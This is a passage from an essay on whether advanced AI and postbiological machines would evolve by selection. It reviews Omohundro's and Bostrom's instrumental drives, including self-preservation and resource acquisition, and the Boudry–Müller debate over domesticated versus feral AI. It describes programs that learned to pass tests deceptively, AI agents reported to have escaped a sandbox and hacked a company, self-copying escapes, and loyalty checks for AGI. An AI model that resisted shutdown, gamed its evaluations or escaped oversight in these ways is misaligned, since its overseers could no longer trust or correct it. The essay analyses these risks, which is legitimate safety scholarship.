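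In a later paper, *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018), Ćirković treats the postbiological stage as possibly temporary. He predicts that in many scenarios, advanced civilizations would merge again with the living universe, until nobody could tell the products of their culture from their natural surroundings. He presents this as radical speculation. If he is right, machines that became part of a living world could end up among things that reproduce and compete. The merged world might instead resemble a carefully managed garden.

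### Expansion without evolution

Even if Rees and Livio are right that the machines would start without animal drives and that selection would never give them any, the machines might still spread, because more matter and energy would help them do what they were designed to do.

Stephen Omohundro made the best-known version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He describes tendencies that he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, "unless explicitly counteracted". A system pursuing a goal has reason to improve itself, because a more capable version would achieve more, and to protect itself, because it can achieve nothing once destroyed. It also has reason to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies drives, but they are steps toward some other goal and need not resemble hunger or ambition.

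Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. Machines with very different final goals may pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Even a paperclip-making machine that placed no value on its own survival would have a reason to stay switched on if it expected to make more paperclips that way.

This reasoning suggests that even Rees and Livio's contemplative machines could have a reason to spread. Imagine a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems, and which already uses all of its star's energy to do so. Using a thousandth of that energy, it could send out a probe with a one-in-a-hundred chance of building an equally productive machine at another star. On average, it would lose 0.1% of its theorems at home and gain about 1% elsewhere. If its goal is to maximise the total number of theorems, however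 long that takes, it should send the probe. That decision doesn't involve selection, but if the new machine inherits the same goal and makes the same calculation, the expanding lineage will soon outnumber any neighbours that stay at home.

The result depends on the machine's goal. A machine whose goal is to prove one particular theorem has much less use for a second star, and one whose goal is to understand every proof itself gains little from a copy many light-years away. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a more direct exception, a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. These exceptions support Rees and Livio's "need not", since designers could in principle build machines whose goals require little, but they don't show that such machines would be typical.

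The argument also assumes that a machine will do whatever serves its goal. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to mean that for these systems the end always justifies the means, and finds this misguided. People who want to win at chess don't usually steal a faster computer, and designers might give machines similar limits. Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for such limits, so the disagreement is partly about how hard they would be to build and whether they would last as machines redesigned themselves.

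Maarten Boudry doubts the argument for a different reason. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he writes that instrumental convergence "rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled". A very intelligent machine might answer hard questions well without pursuing any goal persistently enough to want another star. Boudry considers natural selection a better-established source of selfish behaviour because it has produced selfish and aggressive creatures and works in any material. His caution seems reasonable, given how little anyone knows about the motives of machines far more advanced than ours. But Rees and Livio still face the problem of the quiet colony, where selection could produce expansion even if no machine planned it.

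A machine with long-term goals might have reason not to send copies of itself to other stars. Omohundro expects most such systems to protect their goals from change, and a copy around a distant star would be hard to supervise. If the copy's goals drifted, the machine would have used its own energy to create a rival. Sending no copies would avoid this but would not protect it from machines sent by others.

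## The case that breeders would stay in charge

Hendrycks expects competition to make machines selfish, and Rees and Livio expect design to end natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich think machines might go on evolving without becoming selfish, much as dogs have. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they think we can infer little from this about what the machines will be like, because that depends on who controls their reproduction.

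They object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He counts selection by companies and customers when he argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but his prediction of selfishness relies on what happened to wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controlled. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people often kill dogs that attack them or keep those dogs from breeding.

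### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces", a way of grading populations, from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). A Darwinian space can be pictured as a graph with an axis for each feature that affects how selection works, and each population is a point on it. Textbook cases of natural selection lie close together in one region, and doubtful cases lie further away.

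One axis is copying fidelity, or how closely offspring resemble their parents. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary terrain in which each location is a possible design and the height is that design's fitness. A population can climb a smooth landscape by many small steps, because a small change in design makes a small difference to fitness. If the landscape is rugged, nearly every change is ruinous, and a population may never reach a better design because all the designs in between are worse. A further axis is how much success depends on an individual's own features. An animal that escapes predators because it has long legs scores high on this axis, and one that outlives its rivals because lightning struck them scores low. Godfrey-Smith also considered how much variation there is and how directly individuals compete.

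Boudry and Friederich add that features can pass sideways between unrelated individuals as well as down from parents. Their examples of marginal cases include most computer viruses, which multiply at different rates but have no source of mutation. Dogs, bacteria and AI models compare roughly as follows:

| | Pedigree dogs | Wild bacteria | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of two parents' genes | Mutation and genes from other bacteria | Mostly deliberate changes, with some trial and error |
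| Inheritance | From two parents | From one parent, with some genes from unrelated strains | From earlier models, rivals' designs and openly shared models |
| Usual size of a change | Small | Small, apart from borrowed genes | Often a large redesign |
| Who decides what multiplies | Breeders | No one | Developers, customers and regulators |

AI models are the least Darwinian of the three. A smooth fitness landscape matters less to an engineer, who can jump to a very different design, than to a population that has to change in small steps. Sideways inheritance, in which traits pass between lineages, also makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning. But a population that borrows traits this way can still be harmful. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares an AI system that finds and adopts useful code with bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from quite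 different bacteria.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important factor is who controls the evolutionary process. In their view, people control it for AI models, as they do for dogs. Godfrey-Smith's main axes leave this factor out, though he called his list incomplete. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already extended Godfrey-Smith's framework to human culture, which he thought becomes less Darwinian as people understand and plan more of it. Boudry and Friederich separate control over variation from control over selection and think the latter has larger consequences. Some plant breeders, for example, bombard crops with radiation to produce random mutations, yet still get the crops they want by choosing which plants to keep.

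This claim is about who determines the outcome, which could still be unpleasant. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean safe. An army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible, just as people have bred some dogs for aggression.

### Aircraft, reactors and poisonous potatoes

Hendrycks doubted that competing companies choose freely. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, and regulators and courts punish them. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures it exposed and the costly settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear reactors have also become safer over the decades, although early critics predicted that competition would erode safety.

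These cases show that competition can reward safety, but not that it usually will. Boudry and Friederich point out two ways AI differs. Engineers understand the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and can design rules around them, but a system that does almost any task can fail in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also can't see why a large AI model behaves as it does. Boudry and Friederich reply that a widely used system will face many kinds of tests, and that for most of history breeders knew nothing about genes. Breeding without that knowledge sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

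The potato example is less reassuring than it seems. Growers could recover from such a mistake because people soon fell ill and potatoes can't spread to other fields on their own. Airline passengers similarly hear about crashes. A market is much worse at removing a product if the harm appears late, falls on people who didn't buy it or makes the product difficult to withdraw.

### Breeding something cleverer than the breeder

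On 20 April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, by the Hungarian evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the Belgian AI researcher Steels. They distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, which is almost the same distinction that Boudry and Friederich make between domesticated and feral machines. Müller and his co-authors also agree with them that the ecosystem scenario is more dangerous. Experiments such as Tierra, in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, have produced cheats and parasites without any intelligence.

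The disagreement is about whether breeders could remain in control. People have bred animals and plants for features such as fur colour or the size of ears of corn, none of which gives a cow or a corn plant any control over whether it reproduces. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but selection for intelligence would make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) adds that nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than humans, so domestication offers no precedent for this.

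In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds with the example of chess programs, which people have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now far surpass the best grandmasters but are no harder to control than they used to be. He concludes that ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

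The chess comparison shows that a machine can become much better at something without becoming more ambitious. But a chess program only chooses moves, and getting better at that doesn't help it obtain a password or rent a computer. A system that writes software and carries out long tasks may learn to do both through its work. Boudry's example is mainly about the motive to escape, while Müller and his co-authors are mainly concerned with the means. A machine with no wish to escape could still copy itself where it shouldn't if that helped it finish a task.

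In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people confuse an animal's goals, which are lasting drives tied to its own survival, with a program's goals, which are narrow and temporary. Boudry writes that current systems do nothing if nobody asks them anything. Readers objected that AI agents now pursue goals for longer, and they pointed to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident counts against the view that AI systems are passive tools. It is weaker evidence against domestication, since breaking into a computer is not the same as leaving descendants, and people still decided which models to build next.

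### Passing the breeder's test

PNAS also published a short letter by Boudry, which condensed his essay on the brooms, and an answer on 2 July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding could go wrong even if people kept control of every copy. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also say there is a trade-off between usefulness and control. An assistant that asks permission before every step is easier to supervise than one that works alone overnight, but most customers would probably prefer the second.

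Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of catching it. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the disaster will happen about ten times a day.

Boudry accepts that testing only behaviour is somewhat risky, but again answers that breeders have always worked this way. Dog breeders, however, did not select with a fixed test. When variants survive by passing a fixed test, selection favours any trait that helps them pass, including tricks that defeat the test's purpose.

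Joel Lehman and colleagues describe a clear example in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of researchers' experiences with evolving programs. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked at first, but then copying rates rose again. Ofria found that the separate environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise those inputs, stop copying during the test and copy quickly again afterwards. When he made the inputs random, programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage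 in the main population.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that this argument is nearly circular, since a system would need to have selfish aims already to have a reason to hide them. Ofria's programs had no aims and evolved deception anyway. Boudry grants that blind evolution can do this. He says a truly Darwinian case would require deceptive agents to beat honest ones over many generations and pass on their deceptiveness, which is what happened with Ofria's programs.

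However, these programs copied themselves, and Ofria could only delete the ones he caught, not choose which ones reproduced. A company that makes every copy of its model has more control. But it still relies on tests to decide which version to copy, so a version that behaves well only during tests has an advantage over one that openly misbehaves.

Boudry claims that selection currently works against deception. He thinks that apparent deception by language models mostly comes from their skill at continuing a story, and that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. When a laboratory notices such behaviour, it retrains the model, but retraining acts only on the deception that the laboratory detects. Newer models score better on tests of whether they do what people want, which could mean that they are more trustworthy or that they have become better at those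 tests.

### Many breeders, or none

Anyone can download and modify an AI model once its developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors say that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors shaping these models, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to get past filters.

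Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making their own choices, often without thinking much about heredity, rather than from a central programme. Because these people wanted different things, dogs developed in many directions. He thinks a variety of human selectors could make it less likely that all AI systems end up selfish in the same way. If a criminal breeds a model for fraud, the harm comes from what the criminal wants, as it does when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette.

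He is right that selection isn't blind just because nobody coordinates the breeders' choices. But having many breeders makes it much harder to prevent something from being bred. If a thousand kennels refuse to breed a dangerous dog and one agrees, the result is a few dangerous puppies. With a dangerous program, one person agreeing to copy it could lead to a million copies by the next day, even if a thousand companies had refused. That person is no longer breeding the programs if the copies can make further copies without help.

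Diversity protects less well against features that are useful for many purposes. Fraudsters, advertisers and armies would breed AI systems for different jobs, but all of them might prefer a system that keeps running when someone tries to interfere with it. That feature could then become common despite the breeders' different aims.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The two sides disagree most directly about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that evolves coding agents, which are programs that write and repair software. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether that version can do something useful and interesting. Because these agents write code, a better one may also be better at producing the next version. Müller and his co-authors cite the system as an example of research that is "edging closer" to an ecosystem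 scenario.

Boudry replies that people still set the fitness criterion. An agent's chance of leaving modified offspring depends largely on how well it fixes software bugs in one set of problems, SWE-bench, and solves coding challenges in another, Polyglot. This is breeding, because people control the agents' reproduction and none of the agents reproduces on its own outside the experiment.

Boudry seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. The Darwin Gödel Machine automates the supply of variation, much as radiation does for plant breeders, except that a language model's changes are not random. The researchers still control selection, because they choose the benchmarks used to score the agents. But they do not choose every trait the agents inherit, and any habit that raises the score will spread, even if they would not have approved of it.

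A system of this kind would no longer fit the breeder scenario if its agents could write their own tests or decide for themselves where to run copies. Müller and his co-authors list agents that reward or deploy themselves among recent developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS by Rana and Singh (2026), tries to make the boundary measurable. They would check whether a system can start new copies without permission, whether changes to its instructions, memory or tools persist, how it produces variation, what pressures select among the variants, and what it can reach in the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine has persistent changes, variation and selection, but by Boudry's description it does not reproduce independently. Rana and Singh would also have developers keep lineage records so that someone could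 trace where a feature came from.

### If some machines escaped

Boudry thinks it plausible that self-copying AI systems will eventually get loose, by accident or through deliberate release. He also agrees with Müller and his co-authors that if people then tried to eliminate an evolving population and missed some, the survivors would tend to be the machines hardest to eliminate. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics in this way.

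Resistance to clean-ups can spread quickly. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose, and 100 of them have a heritable change that makes them harder to detect. A clean-up destroys 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, and the survivors then multiply until there are a million again. Each round multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 50. After three rounds, resistant copies outnumber ordinary ones by about 12 to 1, and the next clean-up removes little more than half of the population. A clean-up is safe only if it leaves no survivors, which is why Müller and his co-authors want human control over reproduction to be centralised and complete.

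Boudry expects escaped AI systems to lead to a long arms race instead of a catastrophe, with people using obedient AI systems to hunt the escaped ones. His main evidence is malware. Computer viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and some alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have still kept up well enough that malware has never taken over the internet.

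Decades of containment are some evidence, but Boudry and Friederich's own account of computer viruses weakens the comparison. They class most viruses as marginal cases because viruses lack a source of heritable variation. A virus that scrambles its code to avoid detection looks different each time but doesn't necessarily get better at spreading. Programmers have made most of the improvements in malware. The record therefore shows that defenders can usually keep up with human opponents, but they have had little or no experience with software that improves through its own evolution.

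Boudry adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey, so even a successful feral machine would probably not wipe people out. This argument works best where the parasite needs its host, and a machine that needs electricity, metal and land might not need people at all. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the authors' warning that an efficient self-copier would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Such machines would not have to be cleverer than people. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates mammals. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots with no more than an animal's intelligence might do serious harm if they were numerous and cooperated as ants do.

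Boudry acknowledges that humans are an exception to his rule about predators, since our ancestors hunted several large animals to extinction. He thinks the comparison fails because feral AI systems would face capable, domesticated ones, whereas the large animals had no such defenders against them. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the defenders staying domesticated, so the earlier dispute about breeding for intelligence applies here too.

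A reader of the essay on the brooms pointed out, in Boudry's favour, that feral dogs differ from wolves. They descend from animals that people bred to be friendly, and they are still more likely to lick a person than to bite one. AI systems that escaped would also start with the features their developers had selected, but how long those features lasted would depend on whether they hindered copying. In the clean-up example, three rounds were enough to replace nearly the whole population.

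### What is left of the disagreement

Both sides now agree that feral selection among AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. The two sides disagree about how close that danger is. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. They say this is not yet evolution but could lead to it. Boudry thinks AI systems remain fully domesticated and that present methods are not bringing them close to feral selection.

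The same difference lies behind their argument over the phrase "Wuhan moment", which Müller and his co-authors used to ask whether a disaster was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas people have bred every AI system so far. The others replied that they meant that scientists knew how new diseases could reach people, and that stricter rules could have blocked those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes in advance, and he thinks feral AI systems would be just as hard to foresee. If he is right, it is harder to be confident that breeders would notice when they were losing control.

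Müller and his co-authors also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think policy should therefore prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution can do harm too. Some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that a risk of irreversible catastrophe may deserve special treatment, but he doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to predict what machines would want. This disagreement hardly affects the ban on release, which both sides support. But a precautionary rule might stop useful research, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, that Boudry regards as ordinary breeding.

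The debate assumes that people are the breeders, which would not be true once machines had outlived us. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent machines could take over the role. Such machines might plan their own evolution by explicit criteria, and they would seem to have little reason to leave it to clumsy, blind selection. One group of machines could breed another, but no one would be selecting among the breeders themselves. However carefully each breeder chose its successors, those that let their numbers grow would outnumber the rest, as in the colony of quiet machines, unless something held them all to the same limits.

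## Could foresight or a single authority stop selection?

Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that only a singleton, an authority with no rivals, could hold every breeder to the same limits. He accepts that evolution might go on producing complex and intelligent things without one, but he fears it would gradually eliminate everything we value about them. He also argues that evolution's record of leading from microbes to minds is weak evidence that it will keep leading somewhere good, because there are no observers on the planets where life died out early.

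### Minds that hire out their thinking

Bostrom's main scenario starts with uploads, which are human minds copied from brains into computers. Engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind that handle arithmetic, language or planning and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that hires a specialist arithmetic module does its accounts better than one that does its own sums. Soon it also hires modules for writing and even for decisions about its personal life. Uploads that keep all their own faculties are like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient competitors slowly displace them. The result may eventually be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because the machines have no experiences or welfare, not because they have replaced people.

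He concedes that human-like minds might survive if modules worked well only when tailored to one another, but he sees no strong reason to expect that. In another scenario the workers stay conscious but have no fun, because those who do drab, repetitive labour leave more copies than those who spend time on friendship or music.

People today don't try to have as many descendants as they can. Few men, for example, devote their lives to donating sperm. Bostrom argues that this is because our desires evolved in different conditions and haven't caught up. Uploads could reproduce without pregnancy or childhood, so their numbers might double in days. Settling space would not provide enough resources for long, even with slower growth. Between the tenth year and the hundredth, the volume that settlers could reach at the speed of light would grow a thousandfold, while a population that doubled every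 year would grow by a factor of about a billion billion billion. Average income would then fall towards subsistence, and a mind that spent anything on hobbies could afford fewer copies of itself.

Art might survive among machines if they used it to advertise their abilities, as birds use song. But Bostrom, as Kershenbaum noted, expects them to have more efficient ways of conveying this information, such as having an auditor inspect them and certify their qualities. Even if they did put on displays, these might be no more beautiful than a toad's croak.

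### What a singleton would have to do

Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that remain conscious and enjoy things for their own sake. One way to protect them is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying errors negligible, but minds also learn, grow and add new abilities, sometimes with results that nobody predicted. To rule out every such surprise, a society would have to ban nearly all experiments. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to do it.

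The other way is to change which features help a mind leave more copies. A singleton could ban the most dangerous types, tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. Suppose that a mind that outsources its thinking leaves 2.2 copies per generation and one that keeps its faculties leaves 2.0. A tax that reduced the outsourcers' copies by a tenth would lower their average to 1.98, and their share of the population would slowly shrink. Bostrom would not try to eliminate the outsourcers, because unconscious machines can be useful and may create more wealth than they consume. Eudaemonic minds only need some niche in which they do best.

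Bostrom's singleton would direct selection, as a breeder does, rather than end it, and it could do this only if it had no competitors. If one country imposed the tax and its neighbour consisted entirely of untaxed outsourcers, the neighbour's population would eventually be far larger. Selection would then be acting on countries instead of minds. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might abandon its tax long before another country overtook it.

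Bostrom thinks a free market would protect conscious minds poorly, even if those who value them were willing to pay to preserve them. Stronger competitors might rob these patrons or claim all the unowned territory first, the patrons' own preferences might change over the ages, and each might leave the expense to others. He also considers a general war in which agents can bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a secure place in the winning alliance, but the winners would then form a singleton anyway, after much destruction.

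The single authority could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a widely shared moral code that included provisions for its own enforcement. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that evolution would go badly without one, and he warns that such an authority could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Goals that travel with the ship

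A singleton that spread through space would face Walton's problem that messages between distant branches take thousands of years. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws, one of which would require colonists to make sure their offspring had the same desire. These checks would become stricter as technology improved. If the singleton didn't yet know how to build such colonists, it could delay colonization until it did.

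Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would make this kind of permanence technically feasible. (AGI usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) They claim that it could preserve detailed statements of many different values perfectly, and that institutions built on it could competently pursue those values for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. A later essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, describes how one might set up such an institution:

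1. The founders write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. They give the AGI enough power to enforce it.
3. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs that do the daily work learn and change, the institution reloads the original and has it check that their goals are still the same.

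Human institutions have no equivalent of the last step. Christiano (2013) points out in *Why might the future be good?* that a charitable foundation can outlive its founder only by hiring new staff, whose values gradually pull the foundation back towards the values of the population they come from. If the founder could be woken every ten years to interview the staff, the foundation would drift much less.

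This is a good answer to the problem of light delay. Two colonies at opposite ends of the galaxy can stay in agreement without exchanging messages if each carries the same constitution and the same original AGI to interpret it. Their drills and frames may diverge, but the next local check would catch a difference in goals. In Lewontin's terms, the machines would still have heritable variation in how they do things but almost none in what they are trying to do.

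The checks would have to be extremely reliable, though. If one new colony in a billion turned out disloyal, settling 100 billion stars would produce about 100 disloyal colonies. Three independent checks that each missed one fault in a thousand would together miss only one in a billion, but three copies of the same AGI would tend to miss the same faults. A disloyal colony deep inside loyal territory might not spread far, but one at the edge could keep moving outward. Pursuers that set off later at the same speed would not catch it until it stopped.

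Interpretations of the constitution could also differ from place to place. Suppose it limits how many colonies each "community" may found, and some machines merge in an unforeseen way that leaves it unclear whether they count as one community or several. Identical judges might rule differently because local machines gave them different evidence. If later judges followed these rulings, the reading that allowed more colonies would tend to spread. Selection would then be acting on interpretations of the constitution, even though nobody had changed its text.

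If a machine kept its goals in a separate file, protecting the file would be enough to preserve them. If its goals were mixed up with the rest of what it knows, anything it learned might shift them slightly, and an old AGI would have to judge the motives of a much more advanced one by questioning it and watching what it did. Ofria's programs learned to recognise his test, and a clever successor would be more likely than they were to recognise that it was being tested.

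Even a perfect system of checks would not restrain competitors that never belonged to it, and its founders would have to agree on what to preserve. Bostrom takes some comfort from a long historical trend towards larger political units, which he thinks a series of catastrophes might speed up. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, is more cautious. Its author admits that his earlier claim that advanced AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years was among the weakest parts of his case.

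### Different ends, the same means

There may be less need for a singleton if competition has little effect on machines' ultimate goals. Carl Shulman argued this in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), ten years before he co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people living rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Locusts would have little advantage, even though they spend nothing on happiness.

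Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians can wait. They can expand almost as fast as possible until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start using the resources they hold. Until then, their probes only have to carry some extra instructions. These might add a billionth to the enormous store of technical and astronomical data that a probe would need anyway, and that data would be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman guesses that the extra load might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than they might lose through an unlucky collision. A reader objected that the plan requires great foresight and self-control, and Shulman answered that it should be easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a person.

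Christiano makes the argument more general. By the logic of instrumental convergence, someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants one full of copies of himself will both gather and defend resources. If both plan well, they will behave alike for a very long time, so competition won't favour either. Animals don't work backwards from distant goals, so natural selection had to shape their desires to produce useful behaviour. Animals and people also can't make offspring that reliably share their values, but machines might be able to.

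Christiano thinks competition would still affect goals in one respect, because it rewards patience. Patient investors eventually own more than impatient ones, and people who care about the distant future make more effort to influence it. He expects preferences about one's own near future to lose ground to preferences about how the world turns out in the long run. He is fairly optimistic because he thinks people's long-run preferences are closer to their moral views.

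Bostrom's hobbyists lose because they constantly spend resources on what they value, since their consciousness and leisure are part of how they work. The Eudaimonians leave that spending until the end. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't need the guard to love the children. Similarly, a eudaemonic mind could use unconscious machines to compete for it and enjoy the proceeds somewhere safe, but only if it stays in control of the machines and can put off most of the enjoyment.

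### When a 1% disadvantage matters

A civilization that is not willing to wait could devote a little of its growth to its other aims as it grows. Suppose two lineages start out equal and one doubles every generation, while the other devotes 1% of its growth to music and so grows by a factor of 1.99. The second lineage's size relative to the first falls by 0.5% per generation, halves in about 140 generations, and is about 1/150 after 1,000. By then the second lineage is vastly larger than when it started, but Bostrom would still count it as outcompeted because its share of the total keeps shrinking.

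No lineage can double 1,000 times, however. If each of the two began with one colony, they would fill 100 billion stars, roughly a galaxy's worth, in about 36 generations, and the musical lineage would still hold about 45% of them. Filling a billion trillion stars would take around 70 generations and leave the musical lineage with just over 41%. Shulman makes a similar point about distance. Even a delay of one part in a trillion would be ruinous in an endless race, but the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race has to stop.

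A small disadvantage is harmless only if territory is both limited and secure. Once the galaxy is full, the musical lineage keeps its 45% for good if each lineage only replaces its own machines as they wear out. But if every vacant site goes to whichever lineage gets a new machine there first, the same 0.5% disadvantage keeps shrinking its share, and the lineage almost disappears after another 1,000 generations.

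### Rivals that want nothing else

Carlsmith uses the term "strategy-stealing" for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. He thinks it may well fail, and that locusts are the most worrying case. If two civilizations were racing for the stars, one wanting happy people and the other paperclips, both would lose by burning whole galaxies to gain a little speed, so both would welcome an agreement not to. Locusts, which want only to grow and consume, would refuse. If burning a galaxy got them to the next one 1% sooner, they would burn it, and anyone who wanted to live there would have to match them or fall behind. Shulman's Eudaimonians would also burn some resources, as long as this increased the total they ended up with, but would stop well before the locusts did.

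Carlsmith admits that choosing the rival that makes the assumption fail is a bit of a cheat, and nobody has shown that locusts would ever arise. But he suspects that competition favors them, because an agent that values power for its own sake may have an advantage over one that has to keep working out why it needs power. Christiano similarly reports that human organizations that value expansion in itself find it much easier to expand. He expects this difference to vanish once machines plan well enough. That is possible, though on Moravec's view of foresight machines would never plan that well. Carlsmith also notes that a lineage that doesn't care what its descendants want saves the resources it would otherwise use to prevent drift. Checking every offspring against a stored original would take such resources.

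Locusts would do less harm if defending a star system were much easier than attacking one. A commenter on the talk thinks this is about 80% likely, because attackers must come a long way and whoever arrives first can prepare. He puts the expected loss from ignoring locusts at about 20% of the future's value. But he adds that the most efficient giant structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack. Carlsmith finds people's confidence about space warfare odd. When an audience member asked about alien locusts, he conceded that a civilization that had restrained its own growth would lose to them or be drawn into an arms race, though he guessed that life is too rare for the two to meet.

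He thinks a world of locusts might be less empty than Bostrom's society of modules. Locusts need spaceships, which probably take great intelligence to build, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious, though nobody knows whether that is true. He considers the danger serious enough to justify restrictions on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values, but such restrictions also frighten him. He compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

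Robin Hanson distrusts central control for other reasons. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that some kinds of system innovate and grow while others decay and die, and suggests that global governance may make the whole world more prone to decay. A failing company usually loses its customers to a better one, and a failing state may lose territory to its neighbours, but a singleton by definition has no rival to replace it. A stored constitution and a loyal AGI might prevent the decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he had overlooked the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values. He had previously worried about one that might rot, cause civilization's suicide or forbid colonization. A competent government with the wrong goals would be harder to remove than any of these, and if Finnveden and colleagues are right about what AGI makes feasible,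 it could last for trillions of years.

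## How accurately would machines copy themselves?

A shared constitution can keep distant machines in agreement only if each new machine receives a correct copy. Copying accuracy also affects whether the rest of the design can evolve blindly. Perfect copies would give selection no blind variation to act on, and copies with too many errors would not inherit their parents' advantages. Human cells fall between these extremes, making roughly one error per hundred million letters of DNA copied. A machine's digital plan could be copied far more accurately, but the machine also has to reproduce its motors and drills.

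### How many errors are too many

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the upper limit for self-copying molecules. Suppose one version of a molecule, the master, makes *a* copies for every one that its mutants make, and a fraction Q of those copies are free of errors. The master keeps its place in the population only if a × Q is greater than 1. If its description has L digits and each digit goes wrong with probability u, then Q is (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL), and the condition becomes

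L < ln(a)/u

This limit is the error threshold. A longer description or a less accurate copier leads to error catastrophe, in which errors build up faster than selection removes them and the lineage loses its original information. A master of 100 digits with a 5% advantage survives only if fewer than about 4.8% of its copies contain an error, or less than one error per 2,000 digits.

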